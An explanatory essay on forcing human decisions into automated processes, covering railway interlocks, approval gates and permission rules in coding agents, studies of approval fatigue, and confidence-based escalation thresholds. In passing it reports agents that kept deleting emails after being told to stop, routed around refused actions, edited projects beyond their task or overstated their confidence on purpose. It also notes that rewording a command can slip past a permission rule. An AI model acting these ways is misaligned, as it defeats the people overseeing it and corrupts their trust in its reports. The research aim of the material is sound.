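# Requiring Human Decisions in Automated Processes: Mechanisms and Justification

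## Forcing a person back into an automated process: parts and purposes

A re-entry constraint is a rule or technical block that stops an automated process from continuing until a person makes a decision. Banks use one when they hold a large transfer until a second employee approves it. Factories use one when a machine stays still after an emergency stop until somebody restarts it. Such constraints are older than computers, but they matter to many more organisations now that software acts by itself where it used to give advice. They require time and staff, and the people they bring in also make mistakes, which raises the question of when they are justified.

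In an invented example, a benefits agency uses software to compare the wages employers report each month with the benefits the agency has paid. When the two do not match, the software calculates an overpayment, writes to the claimant with the amount, and starts deducting it from their benefits 28 days later. One claimant is a warehouse worker whose employer reported three months' wages in a single month. The software treats this as a month of high earnings and calculates a £1,200 debt that she does not owe. The two months with no reported wages would cancel out the debt, but the software checks only for overpayments.

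This is an automated decision loop. The software observes by reading the records, decides by computing a debt and selecting it for recovery, acts by sending the letter and making the deduction, and then repeats. The repetition matters because a mistake from one pass becomes an input to the next. Next month the software reads new wage records together with the agency's own ledger, which now lists the £1,200 as an ordinary debt.

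Writers on automation usually classify such systems by the person's role. A person is in the loop if the process needs their decision before it can act, as when a caseworker must approve each recovery. A person on the loop watches a process that runs without them and can step in, as when a supervisor monitors the day's deductions on a dashboard. If the person is out of the loop, nobody can intervene before the software acts. These labels are loose, because a caseworker who approves 400 recoveries with one click still counts as in the loop.

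A re-entry constraint puts a person in the loop at a set point, even if the rest of the process runs with people on the loop or out of it. It differs from an optional override in what happens when nobody acts. Suppose any caseworker at the agency can press a "cancel recovery" button at any time. This may save the warehouse worker from the deduction if she phones and reaches somebody sympathetic, but nobody has to open her file, and if nobody does, the deduction goes ahead. Under a re-entry constraint, no money is deducted if nobody opens her file.

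### The five parts

Suppose the agency adds a rule that no recovery above £500 may start until a caseworker has approved it. The trigger is the condition that brings the person in, here a debt above £500. The hold stops the process until that person decides, which the payment system does here by rejecting any deduction that lacks an approval code. The reviewer is the person who decides based on the information provided, here a caseworker who sees the employer's wage reports, the payment history and any reply from the claimant. The reviewer's powers are to approve the recovery, change the amount, cancel it, or ask the claimant for payslips. The default is what the system does if nobody answers in time. The agency's default is to wait, so the case sits in a queue and the claimant keeps her full benefit.

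With all five in place, the warehouse worker has a fair chance. The caseworker notices one very large wage entry between two empty months, asks for payslips and cancels the debt.

If only the default changes, so that a recovery goes through when the caseworker doesn't respond within ten minutes, the process becomes a delay with an optional override. If 25 cases arrive each hour and each takes the caseworker five minutes, the caseworker decides 12 and the other 13 are approved automatically. If the software does its monthly run at 2 a.m., when no caseworker is working, every recovery goes through by 2:10. The trigger, the hold, the caseworker and the buttons all remain, so the agency can still tell an auditor that large recoveries pass through human review.

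Mistakes in the other parts can defeat the rule just as completely. If the agency applies the £500 trigger to each deduction instead of each debt, a £1,200 debt that the software collects in twelve monthly deductions of £100 never reaches a caseworker. If the hold covers the deduction but not the letter, the government tells the claimant she owes £1,200 before a caseworker has reviewed the debt, and some people in her position will borrow to pay it. A caseworker who sees only the final figure cannot notice the lump of wages that produced it. If the caseworker can only approve the debt or send it back for recalculation, the software will read the same records in the same way and produce £1,200 again.

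### Three arguments for requiring a person

According to the capability argument, a person should decide only where they decide better than the machine. If the machine does better, a required human decision adds mistakes as well as cost.

According to the risk argument, a person should make the decision when human review would prevent losses greater than its cost. This can hold even if the machine is better on average, because a reviewer may catch some of its errors.

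The accountability argument is that someone must be able to explain a decision to the people it affects, answer for it and bear a sanction if it was wrong. In some fields the law requires this. Software cannot do these things in the required sense, however accurate it is.

These lead to different rules at the benefits agency. Suppose an audit finds that the software gets 3 in 100 recoveries wrong, while caseworkers who do the whole job themselves get 6 in 100 wrong. Under the capability argument, the agency should leave recoveries to the software, except perhaps for any kinds of case, such as lump-sum wages, where caseworkers make fewer errors.

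The risk argument also depends on the cost of each kind of error and of the review itself. Among 1,000 recoveries above £500, the software gets 30 wrong. Caseworkers review all 1,000, catch only 10 of the 30, and block 40 that were sound. Suppose a wrongful deduction costs a claimant £2,000 in rent arrears and fees, a wrongful block costs the agency £50 in delay, and each review costs £10. The review then prevents £20,000 of losses and costs £12,000 in reviews and wrongful blocks. The agency should require it, even though the caseworkers miss most of the software's errors and make more errors than the software overall. For small recoveries, where a mistake might cost the claimant £200, the same review would prevent only £2,000 of losses for the same £12,000.

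Under the accountability argument, the size of the debt matters much less, because even a claimant who loses £30 a month can ask why, and an official owes her a reason. This might require a person to review every recovery, or only those that claimants dispute, which is a different trigger. It also affects what the reviewer needs to see and be able to do, since an official who saw only a figure and an "approve" button could not give the claimant a reason.

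### From interlocks to software agents

The hold has the longest engineering history of the five parts. In 1856 John Saxby patented a mechanical system for interlocking railway points and signals. With interlocking, a signaller cannot clear a train until the equipment shows that its route is safe. The machine holds back the signaller, and only the position of the points, not anyone's judgment, releases the hold.

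*Directive 2006/42/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2006), the EU's law on machine safety, allows a machine to restart after a stoppage only when someone deliberately operates a control. Releasing an emergency stop "must not restart the machinery but only permit restarting", so lifting the hold and deciding to continue are two separate acts. However, a machine in automatic mode may restart without anyone's intervention if this creates no hazard, so the requirement for a person depends on whether an unattended restart could hurt somebody.

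Sometimes it matters who the reviewer is. American employers must keep machines locked off from their power supply during maintenance, and ISHN's *OSHA The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout) 1910.147*, a trade publication's guide to the rule, lists among their duties a policy that only the employee who applied a lock may remove it, with a limited exception. That employee's hands may be inside the machine, so the decision is theirs even if a foreman knows just as well whether it is safe to start.

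Two-person rules arose from distrust of people more than of machines. Iklé (1958) proposed putting locks on nuclear weapons themselves in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation. Reiter recounts in *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* that the United States introduced a "two-man rule" in the late 1950s, which required two people to act simultaneously to fire any nuclear weapon, so that one deranged officer could not do it alone. In 1962 it fitted coded locks to most of its weapons, though not the navy's. A reviewer's powers can be narrow, as they are for the crews of Minuteman missiles. Two officers check the launch order against a sealed code and turn keys in slots too far apart for one person to reach. They confirm that the order is genuine but have no authority to judge whether it is wise.

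The protection comes from requiring both officers, not from any assumption that the second judges better than the first. The idea has spread well beyond weapons. Many banks require two authorised users for a wire transfer, and Amazon's cloud service lets a customer block a sensitive operation until, for example, three members of a team of five approve it within a limited time.

The best-known attempt to describe how people and computers divide a decision is the ten levels of automation in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled vehicles and mechanical arms. Their original table ran to three pages. The table below follows the condensed version that most later writers use, with an added column for what happens if the person does nothing.

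| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
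| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts alone | The action goes ahead |

For re-entry constraints, the important distinction is between levels 5 and 6. The agency's original rule, at level 5, needs a person. The ten-minute version, at level 6, does not, even though the two can share a screen layout. Sheridan's laboratory at MIT had a working example of a hold at the time, a computer-controlled arm named SUPERMAN. When the operator pressed its stop button, the arm ceased all action until the operator signalled it to continue or to stand by.

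The scale was a sketch of design options, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken it more seriously than expected. Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls it "mind-limiting", because a single line from human control to automation implies that more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman treats them as two dimensions and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. The benefits agency example supports this criticism, since no single number can describe software that collects the records, finds the discrepancy and drafts the letter without help, while the deduction waits for a caseworker. An earlier refinement, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, describes this case better. It splits automation into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), so a designer can put the constraint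 at one stage and automate the rest.

Researchers still use the ten levels. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied them to data-analysis tools in which a person and a program both take the initiative, and found only five of the ten in use. One tool proposes merging or splitting groups of documents and gives the user some time to accept or decline. At the highest level the review found, the system acts by itself and then informs the person.

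Software agents, programs in which a language model pursues a task by using other software, repeat the old loop under new names. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps as perceive, retrieve, plan, act and observe, and identifies three common ways to bring a person in. The agent may pause for approval before a consequential action, as coding agents do with permission prompts. It may act first, then show the results for inspection before committing them or continuing. Or it may run alone until it meets a warning sign, such as sensitive data, an irreversible step or low confidence.

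These controls sit in the harness, the software around the model that governs which tools it can use and when it must stop. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat autonomy as a setting of the harness, which an organisation can adjust for each task and tool. Removing an interlock in a factory required physical work on the machine, but one edit to an agent's configuration file can take the person out of the loop without changing the model.

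## Approval gates: holding an action until a person agrees

An approval gate holds a proposed action until a person approves, changes or rejects it. In a software agent, the gate usually appears as a dialog box where the person allows or refuses a command. The harness runs several steps before and after the box appears, and a mistake in one of them can let through an action the person would have rejected, or even one they did reject.

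### One command from proposal to result

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to fix a bug. The agent edits a file and next needs to run the project's tests. The model cannot run anything itself, so it produces a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool (here, the command line) and its input (here `npm test`, a common command for running tests). The harness reads the message and determines what happens next.

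Claude Code first compares the command with rules that the developer or their employer has set. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule blocks a command, an ask rule sends it to a person, and an allow rule lets it run. It checks the rules in that order and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. A team that denies every command beginning with `aws`, which controls Amazon's cloud service, therefore cannot make an exception for a harmless one.

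The order in which a system checks its rules can determine whether a person is asked. The agent system from Docker, a company that makes tools for packaging and running software, checks allow rules before ask rules. Suppose a team allows all commands for Git, the program that tracks versions of code, but adds an ask rule for `git push`, which sends code to a shared server. Claude Code holds the push until a person approves it, while Docker's system lets it go ahead because the broad allow rule matches first. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) also puts the person last, to handle any action that no rule has denied or allowed.

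The harness applies these rules whatever the model produces. A written instruction to the model gives much weaker protection. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. Rules also have gaps, because they match the text of a command. A rule that stops `git push` will miss `git -C . push`, which does the same thing.

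In this example no rule covers `npm test`, so the harness pauses the run and shows the developer a prompt. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents can keep a run paused indefinitely. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to that company's toolkit, explains how a program can save the whole state of a paused run to a file or database and shut down. If somebody approves the action the next morning, the program loads the saved state and continues where it stopped.

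Claude Code's prompt for `npm test` shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the command and up to four answers. The developer can agree once, agree and not be asked about `npm test` again, hand the review to an automated check, or refuse. Some toolkits also let the reviewer edit the action, for instance to correct the recipient of an email. LangChain, which makes one of these toolkits, advises keeping edits small because a heavily altered action may lead the model to change its approach and run the tool again.

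If the developer refuses and gives a reason, Claude Code passes the reason to the model and the agent continues. But a refusal covers only one call, and the agent may find another way to the same result. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. After one interviewee had refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish refusing an action, such as reading a password file, from refusing any approach that needs the password.

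An approval gate can also fail when the run resumes. LangChain lets developers attach a test to a tool so that only some calls pause, which a shop might use to hold refunds above £100. LangChain repeats the test when the run resumes. If a call no longer meets the condition, perhaps because the exchange rate has moved, LangChain ignores the reviewer's answer and runs the action, even if the reviewer rejected it.

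### What to hold, and how long an approval lasts

Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and by how much damage they could do. A change to a file that Git tracks is easy to reverse and affects one project, so it can run without a prompt. Deleting a customer database is hard to reverse and could do a lot of damage. Practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues made similar distinctions: 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 76.6% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

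Reading fits this scheme less well than those answers suggest. It changes nothing on the computer, but it can expose a password to a stranger, and nobody can undo that. In the same survey, 61.7% of respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A gate that allows every action that leaves files intact will therefore miss some of the actions users mind most.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code, ranging from one that asks before most edits and commands to one that skips nearly all prompts. Even the most permissive mode requires approval for any action covered by an explicit ask rule and, unless the user turns this check off, for deleting certain critical folders.

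An approval can apply once, until the session ends, or indefinitely. In Claude Code, permission to edit files without asking ends with the session, while "don't ask again" for a command usually creates a rule for all future sessions in that project. The software offers these broader options only when the prompt can show everything they would allow. Users can also write rules by hand. A rule that allows every command starting with `python` lets the agent run any Python program, including one it wrote a minute earlier. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such always-allow choices "silently widen the trusted surface".

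Standing rules might still protect users better if the users set them calmly in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model passed on to them. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

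The group that approved each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, while the group with standing rules blocked about 40%. The standing-rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. They saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average against 18, but were more likely to agree to the overreach they saw. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, although the experiment cannot show this. Yan also recruited some of this group later than the others, which weakens the comparison. Not every approval was a mistake. Nearly everybody let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, and some may have liked the idea.

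When an agent proposes several actions at once, the harness can present them to the reviewer together or one at a time. Grouping them interrupts the reviewer less and shows how the actions fit together, but it also makes it easy to approve some without reading them. LangChain's toolkit groups actions by default, though the company recommends separate review for new agents and plans to make that the default.

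As at the benefits agency, a gate that lets an action proceed when nobody answers only delays it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends an approval screen that tells users the agent will pause if they do not respond. Pausing makes little sense for a script that runs overnight with nobody watching, so Claude Code has a mode for such cases that refuses any action that would otherwise prompt for approval.

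### Showing the reviewer what will happen

The approval screen needs to show the actual command as well as a description, because the description may come from the model. If the model has misread the task or followed malicious instructions hidden in a web page, both the command and the description can be wrong. Some products ask for permission without giving any context, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites ChatGPT Actions and the default setting of the agent Manus as examples.

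Even when a prompt shows the exact command, a person may not be able to tell what it will do. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever `setup.py` contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, typically showing a command without indicating what it would do to their files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, so there was no review. Some reports involved both problems.

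*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests colouring each request by how easily the user could undo it and adding an expandable panel that gives the agent's reasons. Salerno and colleagues want prompts to show whether an action can be rolled back and how. This would help with a deletion, where recovery depends on whether there is a backup. It would help less with `python3 setup.py`, since the software would first have to work out what the script does.

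### What people approve in practice

In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most permission prompts in Claude Code with auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions. The company's first reason, given in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), was that people had approved 97% of the prompts. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

The 97% approval rate does not by itself prove that reviewers were careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all commands. Measuring the share of dangerous commands that reviewers caught requires knowing which commands were dangerous.

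Other evidence also suggests that people approve many requests out of habit. When Salerno and colleagues surveyed people about permissions, 47.7% reported reading requests carefully, 33.6% skimming them and 20.6% approving by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues consider an underestimate because it was self-reported. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". Another noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring".

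This decline in attention as requests pile up is called approval fatigue. Gomes and McPeak describe the same pattern in a piece for Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool and also moved to automated review. Approval fatigue makes it harder for software to learn a user's preferences from past answers. Somebody who has clicked "yes" 200 times may want the software to stop asking, or may have been too tired to read the last 150 requests.

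Many Claude Code users had already removed the prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking. 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much. About 62% had at some point either skipped all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose as they gained experience.

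The agent can instead run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. Switching off the approval prompts, by contrast, takes one setting.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the command could not run.

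The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester approved, while testers rejected only 6 that it allowed. These counts fix the rest of the table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
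| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the check had both reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check did alone. The testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the check also blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed, where their help would have been most useful. The 5% figure rests on a few cases, but it suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to recognise.

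Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the testers' decline. Unless the vendor randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, some of the decline may instead come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly see more prompts. But fatigue cannot explain why testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands near the start.

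The test setting may have lowered the 13.6% figure. The testers were not working on their own code, and a bad command could not harm them, so a tester who noticed one could reasonably have thought that it did not matter in a practice environment. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects. However, knowing that they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful. On balance, 13.6% is probably too low for developers protecting their own systems, but the study does not show by how much.

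Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it gains if customers let agents run for longer. Its announcement gives no false block rate for the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still missed 11%. Willison also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that the check stops attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

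Anthropic offers some evidence from real work. It examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026 and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those using the check. This is consistent with the experiment, which used an artificial setting. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

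The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The catch rate of 13.6% casts doubt on this advice. The advice makes sense if an engineer reviewing a few important requests about a familiar system behaves differently from a tester clicking through a long session. That seems likely, but the experiment did not test it.

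### A game in which threats were common

People did much better in a browser game that put them in the same position. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays, in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players caught about two thirds of them, nearly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

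Players knew they were looking for threats, and roughly every third command was one. In ordinary coding, a developer can work for weeks without seeing a threat. The game is therefore weak evidence of how often people would catch a dangerous command at work. It is more useful for comparing different kinds of command.

Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete the whole disk. They missed 35% of commands that accessed things outside the task, such as the file holding the user's Amazon cloud credentials. They did worst on `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. That command runs a script stored in the project, and in the game the script sent data to an outside server. The script's text was in the log just above the prompt, so showing reviewers what a command does helps only if they read it.

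The players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands, including 45% of requests to clear out old build files, a routine step, and 59% of requests to download packages from a company's internal server. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. A wrong refusal loses a player a few points in the game, but at work it delays the agent, and Wauters expects that frequent needless questions will eventually make people less vigilant.

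### Why plans may get more scrutiny

Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests, perhaps partly because plans gave them more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* ranks plans and diffs (displays of the lines that a file edit would change) as the most informative things an agent can present for approval. Most approval prompts in commercial products show the least informative, a raw command on a single line.

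Assessing a plan also takes a different kind of judgement from assessing a command. The developer mostly has to know what they want, which they know better than anyone, rather than what a command will do to a particular computer. Plans are also rarer and come before the work starts, while commands interrupt it dozens or hundreds of times a day. Some products, including the coding agent Devin, therefore ask for approval of the plan instead of each step.

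However, the two rejection rates measure different things. A developer may reject a harmless plan because it is clumsy or incomplete, and asking for a better one takes little effort before any work has been done. The 39% rate shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they would notice a harmful step. Anthropic's experiment did not test this, since it swapped in dangerous commands but no dangerous plans.

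Approving a plan also does not fully determine what the agent will do while carrying it out. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too, which its permissions allowed.

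## Escalation thresholds: deciding which cases go to a person

An approval gate that holds every command sends people many requests, most of them harmless. An escalation threshold sends a case to a person only when its uncertainty, its stakes or a count of failures passes a set level, and leaves the rest to the machine. The designer has to choose that level and find a measurement that rises when the machine is about to make a mistake.

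### Chow's rule with a fallible reviewer

The usual starting point is Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which deals with pattern recognition, such as reading handwritten digits. The software may reject a digit instead of guessing, but each rejection has a cost, such as the wages of a clerk who reads it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates the rule that the software should reject a case when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the cost of rejecting. If a misread digit costs £1 and having the clerk read it costs 10p, the software should reject any digit it has more than a 10% chance of misreading.

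This rule charges the same amount for every rejection, which suits a clerk who never misreads anything. The benefits agency's caseworkers do make mistakes. Let *m* be the probability that the software is wrong about a case, *h* the probability that the caseworker would be wrong about it, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of a review. Leaving the case to the software costs *mL* on average. Escalating it costs *c* + *hL*, because the agency pays for the review and also for the caseworker's mistakes. Escalation is therefore cheaper when *mL* > *c* + *hL*, or, dividing by *L* and rearranging:

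*m* − *h* > *c* / *L*

Suppose an error costs £2,000, a thorough review with payslips costs £40, and caseworkers get 5% of cases wrong. Then *c*/*L* is 2%, and the agency should escalate cases where the software has more than a 7% chance of error. For a case with a 10% chance, the software's decision costs £200 on average and the caseworker's costs £140. For a case with a 4% chance, the software's decision costs £80 and the caseworker's still costs £140. An agency that assumed its caseworkers were perfect would set the threshold at 2% and lose money on average by escalating cases between 2% and 7%.

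The formula assumes that the caseworker decides from scratch. At an approval gate, the caseworker usually checks a decision the software has already proposed, and catches a share *k* of its errors. If we ignore sound decisions that the caseworker wrongly blocks, a review saves *kmL* on average, so it is worthwhile when *m* is above *c*/(*kL*). If caseworkers catch a third of the errors, as in the agency's earlier example, the threshold is 6%. With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, it would be nearly 15%.

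If the agency does not want to put a number on the harm of a wrongful debt, it could cap the error rate among automated decisions and automate as many cases as the cap allows, or fix the share of cases it automates and keep errors as low as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a single cut-off on risk. They also show that the software needs only a score that ranks cases correctly by risk, not an accurate probability.

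### Learning where people do better

The 5% error rate is an average. Caseworkers might be very good at spotting lump-sum wages and poor at converting foreign earnings, and a single value of *h* would then send them some of the wrong cases. A method called learning to defer trains the software to estimate which cases the person would decide better, instead of assuming one human error rate for every case.

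*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the method with the example of a model that detects skin cancer. The model is unreliable on melanomas without pigment, so under Chow's rule it passes them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. The paper shows that the older approach is a special case of its method, in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every case.

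Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the rule for when human review is free: defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. To teach a model this rule, they add "defer" to its possible answers and train it on examples that include both the correct answer and the person's answer. Training rewards "defer" whenever the person was right, so it can focus the model on cases that people find hard.

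The test used small photographs and a simulated person who was right 95.2% of the time and whose mistakes followed those of real crowd workers. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time. The model classified about half of the images itself and got 99.2% of those right. A system that estimated the model's and the person's confidence separately reached only 95.1%, no better than the person alone.

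Deferral can also make a system less fair. Mozannar and Sontag paired a hate-speech classifier with a simulated moderator. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other tweets, while the moderator's gap was 3 points. When the system chose between them by confidence, the gap grew to 45 points. An agency that checked its software and its caseworkers separately would miss an effect like this.

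Learning to defer also requires the right answers for past cases, which the benefits agency often lacks. If a claimant pays an incorrect debt without protest, the record looks correct. Reviewers' accuracy can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning. A rule that rightly sent them a case at eight might be wrong to send it at eleven. The paper's method adjusts the rule using the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers.

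### Where confidence misleads

All these rules depend on the software's estimate of its own chance of error. A model is calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that a constant bias in confidence shifts the threshold by the same amount. If the agency's software understates its chance of error by 6 points, a 7% threshold works like a 13% threshold, and a case with a true 10% chance of error never reaches a caseworker.

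The biases of AI agents can be much larger. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on three of the strongest models at the time, then asked the same models to review the results and estimate the chance of success (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, 2026). Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of tasks and predicted 77%. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% and predicted 73%. Across all the models and ways of asking, 62% of the predictions about failed tasks gave at least a 70% chance of success, so a threshold at 70% would have let those failures through.

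A simple statistical adjustment can correct a model's average overconfidence, and it worked well for GPT-5.2-Codex, but it cannot make the model better at telling good work from bad. Given one success and one failure, GPT-5.2-Codex rated the success higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the adjustment, most of its estimates would therefore be near 35%, and a threshold would escalate nearly everything or nearly nothing. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found agents overconfident, but treats their confidence as useful for ranking cases.

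An average can also hide errors in opposite directions. In the tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, GPT-5-mini's estimate of its accuracy was nearly right overall, at 80% against a true 78%. But the estimate was up to 38 points too low on some groups of loan applications and up to 27 points too high on some groups of Wikipedia comments. A single threshold would send too many of those applications to a person and too few of those comments. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) found that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for different classes work better. The benefits agency could set one threshold for lump-sum wages and another for regular salaries.

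Some overconfidence may be strategic. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a language model learned its true chance of being correct on each task before reporting its confidence to a user who might delegate the task to it. It still reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks. More accurate self-estimates would not fix that, which is a reason to estimate an agent's reliability from its past results instead of its reported confidence.

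*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. A case is ambiguous when similar past cases had different answers, and a well-calibrated model will assign it low confidence. A case is novel when the training data contained few or no similar cases, and the model may still assign it high confidence because it applies patterns learned from other cases. If the agency started paying benefits to fishing crews who earn a share of each catch, software trained on monthly salaries might classify one good month as undeclared income. The agency could separately measure how far each case is from the training data and send distant cases to a person, even when the model's confidence is high.

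Both checks could miss the warehouse worker's case. If the software ignores the empty months around it, one month of high pay is neither rare nor ambiguous, so the software might report a 1% chance of error and start the deduction. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) counts errors made at 90% confidence or more separately because a confidence threshold cannot escalate them. These errors are also missing from the agency's records, since caseworkers correct only the cases they see. To find them, the agency has to review a random sample of the cases the software decided with high confidence.

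The sample can also improve the threshold. *JEV-as-a-Judge* describes a system in which one model judges answers and passes the doubtful ones to GPT-6, a stronger model. With 96 labelled examples to set the threshold, the system typically escalated 32% of cases and had an error rate of 5.2%. With 384 examples, it escalated 13% and the error rate fell to 2.9%.

### Triggers that do not depend on confidence

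A trigger can instead depend on what the action would do or on what has already gone wrong. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which an agent contacts a person when its confidence in the next action is low, when the action is on a list of critical or irreversible ones, or when the agent is stuck in a loop or has reached its step limit. In the paper's simulated example, an agent repairing an online shop's checkout service finds two configuration files and cannot tell which is in use. Its confidence is below 80%, so it asks an engineer. Later, the engineer must approve a restart of the live system, however confident the agent is, because that action is on the list.

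These two requests also need different answers. The agent needs a fact about the files, but for the restart it needs permission, which it would lack even if it knew everything about the system.

High stakes are a better reason to add a person's check than to replace the machine's judgment with a person's. If an error cost £200,000 instead of £2,000, the threshold for a caseworker who decides afresh would fall only from 7% to just over 5%. When the software's chance of error is below 5%, the caseworker is more likely to be wrong than the software, and high stakes make that worse. But for a caseworker who checks the software's proposal and catches a third of its errors, the threshold would fall from 6% to 0.06%. No software can estimate its own chance of error that precisely, so the agency would do better to hold every case of that size for a check, provided that wrongful blocks still cost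 little.

Irreversibility is a similar trigger. A wrong deduction that the agency can refund the next day does less harm than one that has already led to an eviction. The weakness of both triggers is that somebody has to list the dangerous actions in advance, and a list broad enough to be safe will also include many harmless ones.

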